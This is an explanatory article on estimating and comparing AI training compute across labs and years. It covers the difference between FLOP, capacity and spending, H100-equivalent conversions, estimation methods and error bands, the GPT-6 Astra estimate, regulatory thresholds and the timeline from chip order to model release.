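# Comparing AI training compute across labs and over time when hardware is bought at different dates

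## Compute used, capacity owned and money spent

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or one multiplication. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and hardware, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. As of mid-2026, this was the largest publicly known training run.

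Developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders estimate it and compare their estimates across companies and years. These comparisons are difficult because a developer acquires its hardware long before the public sees the model.

Suppose a lab buys 1,000 AI chips in 2023, trains a model on them for four months of 2024 and releases the model in 2025. How much compute the lab appears to have depends on the date. At the end of 2023 it has spent a lot of money and owns new hardware, but has trained nothing on it. By the end of 2024 it has finished a very large training run that outsiders don't know about, and it has probably bought more chips. On release day in 2025 the public learns of a model trained on the original 1,000 chips, while the lab may now run several thousand newer ones. Each description is correct for its date, but combining the chips from one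 date with the model from another gives a badly wrong estimate of the lab's size.

Labs grow fast enough for this to matter a great deal. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI could use computing power equal to about 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, an estimated 386,000 a year later, and about 1.74 million a year after that, a 17-fold rise in two years. Single sites change even faster. Epoch AI's records of large data centres show that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had no computing power in operation in June 2025, the equivalent of 250,000 H100s by late December, and about 510,000 by late May 2026.

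### A total, a rate and a bill

Much of the confusion comes from using "compute" for at least three quantities. Training compute is the total used to train a model, measured in FLOP, and is fixed once the run ends. Capacity is the combined peak speed of the chips an organisation or site can use at a particular moment, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Spending is the number of dollars spent over some period. The abbreviations add to the confusion because FLOP and FLOP/s look similar, and many writers use "FLOPS" for either.

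One formula connects the total to the rate:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Peak FLOP/s is the highest speed in the manufacturer's specification. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a training run achieves, typically 30 to 50% for large runs. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips across the network, and that no training job divides perfectly among thousands of processors.

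The imaginary lab's chips each have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, close to that of an H100, and its training run lasts 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, at 40% utilisation. A thousand of these chips have a capacity of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation they perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the whole run. Two thousand chips would reach the same total in 58 days if utilisation held up, so a model's training compute alone is not enough to work out how large a cluster its developer had.

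The same arithmetic can be applied to xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the leading known AI cluster in March 2025. It had 200,000 Nvidia chips and a capacity of about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts its hardware cost at $7 billion. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster performs 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and would need about 72 days to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4. This is only a plausibility check, since the actual run may have used fewer chips for longer, or arithmetic at a different precision.

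Capacity sets a ceiling on training compute, and labs stay well below it. Part of a lab's fleet is always busy with inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and development. Most of the research half also goes to work other than training the released models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* draws on the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and finds that they spent more on experiments and other preparatory work than on final runs. Three companies, counting OpenAI, are a small sample, but they show that a lab that has doubled its capacity has not necessarily doubled the size of its largest training run.

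Labs also don't always own the capacity they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind's parent owns an enormous fleet, but much of it serves advertising, search and outside customers. xAI, renamed SpaceXAI after SpaceX bought it, still owns the original Colossus site, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user. Whether the site counts toward SpaceXAI's total or Anthropic's therefore depends on whether chips are counted by owner or by user.

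### What the money buys

Money spent is the easiest of the three quantities to find, because companies report it to investors. It is also the least reliable guide to the other two, partly because of when the money is spent. The hyperscalers, the handful of companies with the largest data-centre fleets, were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Some of that went on data-centre leases and power contracts for capacity that did not yet exist, and some on maintaining existing systems.

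The same spending also buys different amounts of capacity in different years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much at its release in 2022 as the company's P100 had in 2016, but performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Buyers also pay upfront for years of use, while renters pay by the hour, so the $7 billion for Colossus can't be compared directly with a lab's annual cloud bill.

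Two companies' relative spending can differ widely from their relative capacity, even when both rent. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing, about 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. Yet at the end of that year Anthropic had about 68% of OpenAI's capacity, according to Epoch AI's central estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) offers several possible explanations. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, so that the annual bill included little of its cost. Anthropic also relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's own chips, which cost less than Nvidia's. The estimate of Anthropic's capacity may also be wrong, because it rests largely on a power figure from an OpenAI memo to investors, and OpenAI is not a neutral source on a competitor.

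### Chips, clusters and number formats

AI chips are processors that perform very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia designs about half of those sold, and the best-known alternatives are Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Each chip draws roughly 1,000 watts at full load. An H100 listed at about $34,000 on release, so the imaginary lab's thousand H100s would have cost about $34 million, excluding servers and networking.

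Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. A cluster is a group of these chips on one campus, connected by fast links, and Pilz and colleagues call large clusters AI supercomputers. To qualify for their dataset, a system must contain chips suited to training large models, sit on a contiguous campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its time. The threshold therefore rises every year, and a system that qualified in 2019 might be far too small to qualify in 2025. One cluster is only part of a lab's capacity, because labs use many sites. Google DeepMind reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 across several sites at once, and OpenAI reportedly did the same with GPT-4.5.

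A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to represent each number. Using fewer bits takes less room but loses detail, which Pilz and colleagues compare to rounding a sum of money to the nearest billion instead of stating it to the cent. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. The H100 reaches about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones.

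Developers trained mostly with 32-bit numbers until the late 2010s, then with 16-bit numbers, and have since begun moving to 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI found that in past cycles a new format took three to four years to come into wide use after hardware supported it. A chip's 8-bit speed can therefore overstate the performance its early buyers got from it.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, counts every operation as one FLOP, whatever its number format. A lab that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore perform nearly twice as many FLOP on the same chips in the same number of days, provided utilisation does not drop. Some of the growth in recorded training compute over time comes from this use of lower-precision operations. It is hard to tell how much, because developers usually do not disclose the format.

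### H100-equivalents

Because fleets contain many kinds of chips, analysts often convert capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same combined peak speed. The unit is probably popular because it is easy to picture, but it doesn't show which number format was used to compare the chips' peak speeds.

Epoch AI currently converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and Amazon's Trainium2 is about two-thirds of one. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed, which gives the chip half the score it would get in a straight 16-bit comparison. In 2024, Epoch AI used 16-bit speed for every conversion (You and Owen, *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge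 AI chips*, 2024). A trend drawn from the 2024 and 2026 figures would therefore mix two different units.

Pilz and colleagues use both rules in one paper. They divide each system's 16-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed in the table that tracks the leading system from year to year. In their comparison of countries, they take each chip's speed in the lowest-precision format it supports and divide by the H100's 8-bit speed. They state this in a note and warn that the unit is good only for a general sense of scale. The table below applies each rule to the same systems to show how much the results differ. Figures marked "about" are conversions from the paper's FLOP/s totals.

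| System or country (March 2025 unless stated) | 16-bit FLOP/s | H100-equivalents, 16-bit rule | H100-equivalents, lowest-precision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, US government (2019) | 3.46 × 10¹⁸ | 3,492 | about 1,750 |
| Colossus, xAI | 1.98 × 10²⁰ | 200,000 | about 200,000 |
| All recorded US systems | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | about 920,000 | 850,000 |
| All recorded Chinese systems | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | about 190,000 | 110,000 |

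Colossus is the same size under both rules, since it consists of H100s and their close relatives. Summit is half as large under the 8-bit rule, because its older V100 chips are fastest in 16-bit. American systems have 4.8 times the capacity of Chinese ones by the 16-bit rule and 7.7 times by the 8-bit rule. (Pilz and colleagues write "almost 9 times", which is more than their own rounded figures give.) The paper does not label the country totals as 16-bit, but their ratio fits the shares of 16-bit capacity that it reports elsewhere, 75% for the United States and 15% for China. The gap most likely widens under the 8-bit rule because the dataset has no 8-bit speed for many of the Chinese chips. The 8-bit figure suits questions about what the newest training methods could get from the hardware, and the 16-bit figure is fairer to machines from the years when nobody trained in 8-bit.

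### Who makes the estimates and who uses them

Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, which maintains open databases of models, chip sales, chip owners and large data centres. In September 2026 it added one on the capacity that leading labs use. Pilz and colleagues built their dataset of clusters with Epoch AI. Commercial firms such as SemiAnalysis and Omdia also track chips and data centres, but they sell the results and rarely show their methods. Epoch AI works from company accounts, press reports, satellite images and whatever analysts release, and its margins of error are wide. Its estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI has a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

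Forecasters use such numbers to project how quickly AI will improve. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario of AI development, uses H100-equivalents, but it counts only chips at least roughly a quarter as efficient as an H100, so its totals leave out some older hardware. Regulators need to know training compute, because several governments place extra duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set number of FLOP. American export controls restrict the sale of fast chips, so they affect capacity. A research funder deciding how large a machine to buy for universities has to consider both capacity and money.

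Nearly all these users are making one of three comparisons. Some compare labs, which requires figures for the same date and a decision about whether to count rented chips. Some compare years, and the same history can show different growth rates depending on whether it is dated by purchase or by release. Others compare companies with public systems, the supercomputers of governments and universities. Number format matters most in this third comparison, because the traditional ranking of supercomputers uses 64-bit arithmetic, which AI developers do not use for training.

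## Estimating the compute of one training run

All three comparisons start with the number of FLOP used to train a single model. Outsiders usually have to estimate this number, either from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran. If the developer discloses none of this, the main remaining evidence is the model's performance.

### Counting the operations

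A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that change during training. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. This calculation is called the forward pass. A backward pass then calculates how to change each parameter to improve the prediction.

In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs two calculations in each layer of the network. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters. The other finds how the error depends on the numbers entering the layer, because the layer before it needs that result for its own corrections. Each calculation is about as much work as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter per token. Together the two passes give the standard formula:

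training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token that the model trains on twice counts twice. Updating the parameters adds very little compute, because developers usually combine the corrections from many tokens into one update. The choice of units has a larger effect, because some software counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total. Epoch AI counts them as two, as chip makers do when they state peak speeds.

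The shortcut formula overestimates the training compute of the original Transformer by 37%. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper from Google, introduced this design, the ancestor of today's language models. Epoch AI went through the model layer by layer and counted 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token in the forward pass. The model trained on 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens, so the forward and backward passes together took about 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. With the model's 213 million parameters, the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸. Most of the excess comes from about 62 million parameters in lookup tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, because looking up a row takes no arithmetic. Without those parameters, the formula comes within 3% of the full count.

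Long texts cause an error in the other direction. Transformers relate each token to the others through an operation called attention, and part of the compute this takes per token grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI's example assumes sequences of 20 tokens. By the same layer formulas, sequences of 1,000 tokens would make the attention layers use about 2.6 times as much compute per token, with no added parameters. The effect is smaller in larger models at the same length, but developers now also train on much longer texts.

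Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which some layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Skipped experts do no arithmetic for that token, so the formula uses only the active parameters, meaning those a token passes through. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 125 billion are active, and trains on 10 trillion tokens. Its training takes 6 × 1.25 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 1 trillion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is eight times too high.

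### Chips and time

Developers sometimes reveal their hardware without revealing the model's design. OpenAI wrote that it trained iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image-generating model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 V100-days. A V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for one day. The V100's peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so Epoch AI calculates:

2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

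The 0.3 is an assumed utilisation. OpenAI did not state the number format, and Epoch AI assumed 16-bit because a large company training in 2020 would probably have made the effort to use the faster format.

The utilisation guess is fairly safe for large labs. Published rates collected by Epoch AI include 25% for GPT-3, 39% for Google's GShard and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, and a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that set out to maximise the rate reached 43 to 52%. The guide cites a subjective estimate of 10% for teams that don't try hard to optimise. A wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger error. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, trained it for a week on one V100 but did not report the precision or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units. Epoch AI estimates that these missing details alone could change the compute estimate fourfold.

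Some papers don't name the chip. For these, Epoch AI's guide suggests using the average peak speed of the chips in other papers from the same year, based on 35 publications. In its table, the 16-bit average rises from 1.87 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2017 to 1.1 × 10¹⁴ in 2018. If a team bought typical chips in 2017 and published its paper early in 2018, the estimate would therefore be based on chips almost six times as fast as the ones it used.

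Leaks can fill the same gaps. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, examined by SemiAnalysis, suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so at 30 to 50% utilisation the run would have used 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This range assumes the leak is right, and would be wider if it allowed for errors in the leaked figures.

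Epoch AI prefers counting operations whenever it knows enough about the model, because this avoids having to guess utilisation. Chip-hours may also include time lost to crashes and restarts, which contributed nothing to the finished model. If both the operation count and the chip-hours are known, each can be used to check the other. Dividing the operation count by the number of operations the chips could have done at peak speed in those chip-hours gives the utilisation the developer must have achieved, and a result of 90% would mean that one of the inputs was wrong.

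### Working backwards from test scores

For the most secretive developers, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from performance. It collects models with known training compute and their scores on many benchmarks, then fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It uses each curve to estimate how much compute a model would have needed to match the secret model's score. To test the method, it hides some scores and checks that the estimates remain reasonable. It can also include whatever outsiders know about the developer's hardware. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate that training Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

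This estimate can be wrong because it assumes that the secret model turned compute into scores about as efficiently as the known ones. To reduce this risk, Epoch AI compared leading language models from 2024 only with models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. But if a lab needed only a tenth of the compute to reach the same scores, the database would still list its model's training compute at ten times the true figure.

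Researchers therefore can't use such estimates to study how compute affects scores. An estimate read off the curve will lie on or near the curve, whatever the lab did. A plot of it would appear to confirm the old relationship and would not show the lab's tenfold gain in efficiency. Epoch AI records the estimation method for each model so that users can filter these entries out.

Epoch AI uses a looser version of the same reasoning to list GPT-4.1 as above 10²⁵ FLOP, because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. The argument from performance is weak here, since GPT-5 also outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks and Epoch AI believes it took less compute.

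### Margins of error

Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three confidence bands, each with a 90% interval. The last column of the table gives a rough probability that, if one model's estimate is twice that of another in the same band, the model with the higher estimate really used more compute. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale.

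| Band | True value within | Range for an entry of 10²⁶ FLOP | Typical evidence | Chance that the larger entry is larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ | Technical details from the developer or another reliable source | 77% |
| Likely | 10 times | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ | A detailed leak, an engineer's remarks on a podcast, the size of a data centre | 64% |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷ | Comparison with models of similar ability, or plausible ranges for time and hardware | 59% |

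Even with good evidence, a twofold difference in estimated compute is a poor basis for ranking two models. In the speculative band, such a ranking is not much better than chance.

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, illustrates the confident band with a lab that reports training on 30,000 H100s for 45 days. At 16-bit speed and 30 to 50% utilisation, that run would take between 3.5 × 10²⁵ and 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range well inside a factor of 3. MedBERT's fourfold ambiguity puts it in the likely band. Epoch AI's guide lists GPT-4 as speculative because the band has to allow for the hardware leak being wrong, even though the arithmetic from the leaked figures spans less than a factor of 2. A label can also overstate the uncertainty in compute, because it describes the least certain of a model's recorded values for compute, parameters and data. A model with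 well-documented compute and a guessed parameter count therefore gets the lower grade.

### The largest estimate: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest training compute estimate in the database, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a December 2026 note by Our World in Data. That is nearly twice the estimate for Grok 4. About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no estimate, and many of these are the newest leading models, so one of them could have used more training compute than Astra. The missing estimates also affect trends over time.

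Our World in Data gives neither the derivation of the Astra figure nor its confidence band. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, contains no compute, parameter or token count. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size. OpenAI's training data summary, published under EU law, gives the amount of data only as a range. Nobody outside the company can count the operations from these sources, which limits how the figure could have been estimated.

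The evidence about the hardware is better. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified them as Grace Blackwell systems. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company used these chips for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026) places the run at the Stargate data centre in Texas.

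A Blackwell chip of this kind has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them perform 10²⁰ operations a second and would need about 109 days to reach 9.4 × 10²⁶, or about 54 days in 8-bit. Both durations are believable, and both fit the dates on LifeArchitect.ai's page *GPT 6*, which lists training as starting around January 2026 and pretraining as ending around July but gives no sources. When the H100 was still the standard chip, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. In 16-bit, that many H100s are about as fast as 80,000 Blackwells, which is consistent with the estimate here.

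The hardware evidence makes the estimate plausible but is not enough to confirm it. OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted, which number format it used or how far above 100,000 the chip count went. An estimate based on vague statements from people in a position to know would normally fall in the likely band, which here means the true value could lie anywhere from 9.4 × 10²⁵ to 9.4 × 10²⁷. The top of that range is hard to believe, because 100,000 chips would need about 18 months to reach it even in 8-bit at 40% utilisation. An error of a factor of 2 or 3 in either direction would not be surprising.

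Even careful outside estimates of training compute can be far off, as Anthropic's models show. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and in many cases far less. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 机器之心, these include models that advanced the state of the art. Vladimir_Nesov, who writes about compute on LessWrong, had estimated about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 models. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he cut that estimate to roughly a quarter of its original value.

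His old guess of 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP under the counting formula. His new guess of 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter gives 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because he calculates the number of tokens from the number of parameters, any error in the parameter count enters the result twice. He also points out that McCandlish wrote "most", so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

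### Which computation counts

These figures all describe the run that produced a finished model. For older models, it hardly mattered whether the figure included post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. Until recently, most language models took about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, so leaving out post-training changed the total by about 1%.

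Epoch AI's rules date from that period and are a little unclear on whether a model's total compute includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Its guide counts the compute used to train any existing model that a developer builds on, but records fine-tuning in a separate column. The description on Our World in Data defines the total as pretraining plus fine-tuning.

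The line between pretraining and post-training began to matter around September 2024, when developers learned to get much more out of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Models trained heavily in this way are called reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that labs could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning compute that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months. Epoch AI therefore thought that the growth could not last much longer than a year.

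The factor of 6 also doesn't hold for reinforcement learning. The model spends much of this stage generating attempts, and generating a token takes only a forward pass, or 2 FLOP per active parameter. If the model generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, generation takes 20 FLOP per active parameter and training takes 6, for a total of 26. An estimate based only on the number of tokens the model trained on would miss more than three-quarters of the compute.

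Each earlier GPT model took more total training compute than its predecessor, but Epoch AI thinks it very likely that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5. Epoch roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. OpenAI could have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required slow experiments on a large model and more good training tasks than it had. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and OpenAI was in a hurry, so it did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result in August 2025.

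Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop, and the estimate for Astra is consistent with that. The estimate is about 15 times the 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI lists for GPT-4.5, a figure it marks as low-precision.

Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote, makes it harder to decide which compute to count. Suppose a lab trains a large model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and has it write 1 trillion tokens for a smaller model, whose own training takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the large model has 500 billion active parameters, writing the text takes 2 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller model's training compute is then 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if only its own run counts, 5.1 × 10²⁵ if the writing counts too, and 5.5 × 10²⁶ if the large model's training counts as well. Counting the writing adds only 2%, while counting the large model's training multiplies the total by about 11. Epoch AI raises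 the question of whether to include the large model's training but doesn't answer it.

The smaller model could not have reached the same quality without the larger one, so an estimate of the compute needed to build such a model from nothing should include both. But a tally of a lab's total compute should not add the larger model's compute to the smaller one's, because the larger model already has its own entry and may have generated training data for several others. Shared pretraining creates the same problem. Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic each keep training a single base model and release several versions along the way. If each release is assigned the full compute of its base, the sum over all releases will exceed the compute the lab actually used.

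Failed runs and experiments are the hardest to trace because they don't produce a released model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as its final run, which means the final run used between 25% and 83% of the total. The estimate was based on three models: OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), BLOOM (2022) and Meta's OPT-175B (2022). All three predate reasoning models. BLOOM and OPT-175B were also attempts to build an open model on the scale of GPT-3, so their developers had less to work out for themselves than a lab at the frontier.

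Newer evidence suggests a higher multiplier, though it comes from company accounts and measures spending rather than compute. The filings of MiniMax and Z.ai imply a multiplier above 2, because they show more spending on experiments and other preparation than on final runs. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI's research used far more compute in 2025 than in 2024, even though its final runs used less.

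Anthropic's accounts suggest an even wider gap. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and that most of it, so at least $4.4 billion, went to research and development. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP cost around $500 million, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $100 million at the same rate. Ten such runs would account for less than a quarter of Anthropic's spending on research compute. The comparison is crude, because Anthropic pays different prices from xAI and its largest models may have needed more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Still, it suggests a multiplier at or above the top of the 2024 range.

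The final training run accounts for a shrinking share of the compute used to develop a model, and that share differs between labs. Two labs could finish runs of the same size in the same month even if one had used several times as much compute as the other to decide what to run.

### Counting for legal thresholds

Lawmakers who tie duties to training compute have had to decide what counts toward it. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act counts activities intended to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose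 models build on this broader definition.

Under California's rule, the smaller model in the synthetic-data example comes to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU also counts the compute used to generate the data, which brings the total to 5.1 × 10²⁵. This difference is tiny next to the tenfold difference between the thresholds, and the model would fall under the EU's rule but not California's. The definitions would matter much more if a regulator also counted the large model's own training, which would take the total past both thresholds. Neither text lists failed runs or small experiments as compute to count, although they may make up most of the compute a lab uses.

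Outsiders also can't estimate compute precisely enough to apply the thresholds. Even if a confident estimate is 5 × 10²⁵, the true value could be above or below California's threshold of 10²⁶, so in practice a regulator depends on the developer's own records. That threshold, which New York's RAISE Act also uses, may now be too high to cover the models it was meant for. By McCandlish's figure, most of the 2026 Claude models fall below it, and backslashN notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026.

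### Compute and capability

Many of Anthropic's strong models fall below 10²⁶ FLOP, which supports the wider objection that FLOP are a poor measure of what a model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that total training compute is a far worse guide to capability than pretraining loss, because better algorithms have driven so much of the recent progress. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. According to 机器之心's account of the argument, Kaplan thinks a developer might one day stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶ FLOP. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter at the AI evaluator METR who similarly prefers loss to compute, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

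Ranking AI models by training FLOP can give the wrong order of ability. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 at coding and search with a smaller training run. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times the compute of GPT-4 but did not clearly outperform the best models from rival labs, most of which used less compute than Behemoth.

Loss is also an imperfect measure because it reflects only pretraining and misses whatever reinforcement learning adds, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scores worse on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index (137 against 149). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, but their index scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

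Loss is also not yet comparable across labs. OpenAI's loss value for o3 is more than three times Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in the same period. The two companies evidently measure loss on different scales, so we can't tell from these values which model predicts text better. An operation, however, is the same at both companies, apart from differences in number format.

The objection therefore rules out using FLOP to rank models by ability, but compute is still a useful measure of what went into them. An outsider can check a FLOP estimate against chips, electricity and time, none of which can be inferred from a loss curve or a test score. Kaplan also grants that compute is perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Claims about better algorithms depend on it too, because efficiency is a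 lab's results relative to the compute it used. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's capability index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Anthropic has not published Fable 5.1's training compute. If it was a third of Astra's, Anthropic is well ahead in efficiency, and if it was the same, the two labs are about level.

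## The dates between ordering chips and releasing a model

To compare a model's training compute with anything else, an analyst first has to choose a date for it, and there are at least seven options. A chip maker announces a chip, a customer orders it, the maker ships it, the customer gets a cluster working, a training run starts, the run ends, and the developer releases the model. For GPT-4, it took almost three years to get from the chip's announcement to the model's release. Outsiders usually know the first and last dates but have to estimate most of the others.

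| Date | Main public evidence | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Chip announced | Press releases | Accurate, but often months before anyone can buy the chip |
| Order placed | Company filings, leaks to the press | Either way; announced deals often come before firm orders |
| Chips shipped | Shipment estimates, statements by buyers and sellers | Too early as a guide to use, because some shipped chips are not yet running |
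| Cluster first operational | Announcements, satellite images, permits, earnings calls | Announcements tend to be late; permits and images of finished buildings tend to be early |
| Training start | Rarely public; usually calculated back from release | Usually too late |
| Training end | Technical papers, interviews | Usually too late if calculated back from release |
| Release | Launch announcement or paper | A few days at most |

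### From announcement to working cluster

Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, but *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives its release date as 21 September 2022. Measuring from the announcement instead of the release adds about six months to the apparent delay of every H100 cluster.

Order dates are the least documented. A cloud company's filings give its total spending on equipment, usually with no breakdown by chip or site, so the best evidence is often a leak. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene* reported a plan to install 64,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips at the Texas campus by 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that the site had about 100,000 by the end of 2025. The two figures may count different things, because Nvidia also uses "GB200" for a module with two GPUs. OpenAI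 said Oracle was in charge of sourcing the hardware, so even an exact order date would be for Oracle's order, not one by OpenAI.

Public commitments are even looser. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI and its partners promised to reach their target of 10 gigawatts by the end of the year. They must have meant agreements rather than machines, because Abilene, the first Stargate campus, had about 0.2 gigawatts of computing equipment in operation at the end of the year.

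Shipment estimates measure hardware more directly, but they vary widely. Pilz and colleagues get about 2.5 million H100s by the end of 2024 when they add up reported annual shipments, and 4.5 million when they extrapolate from one estimate of quarterly production. Both totals may include chips in clusters that were not yet working.

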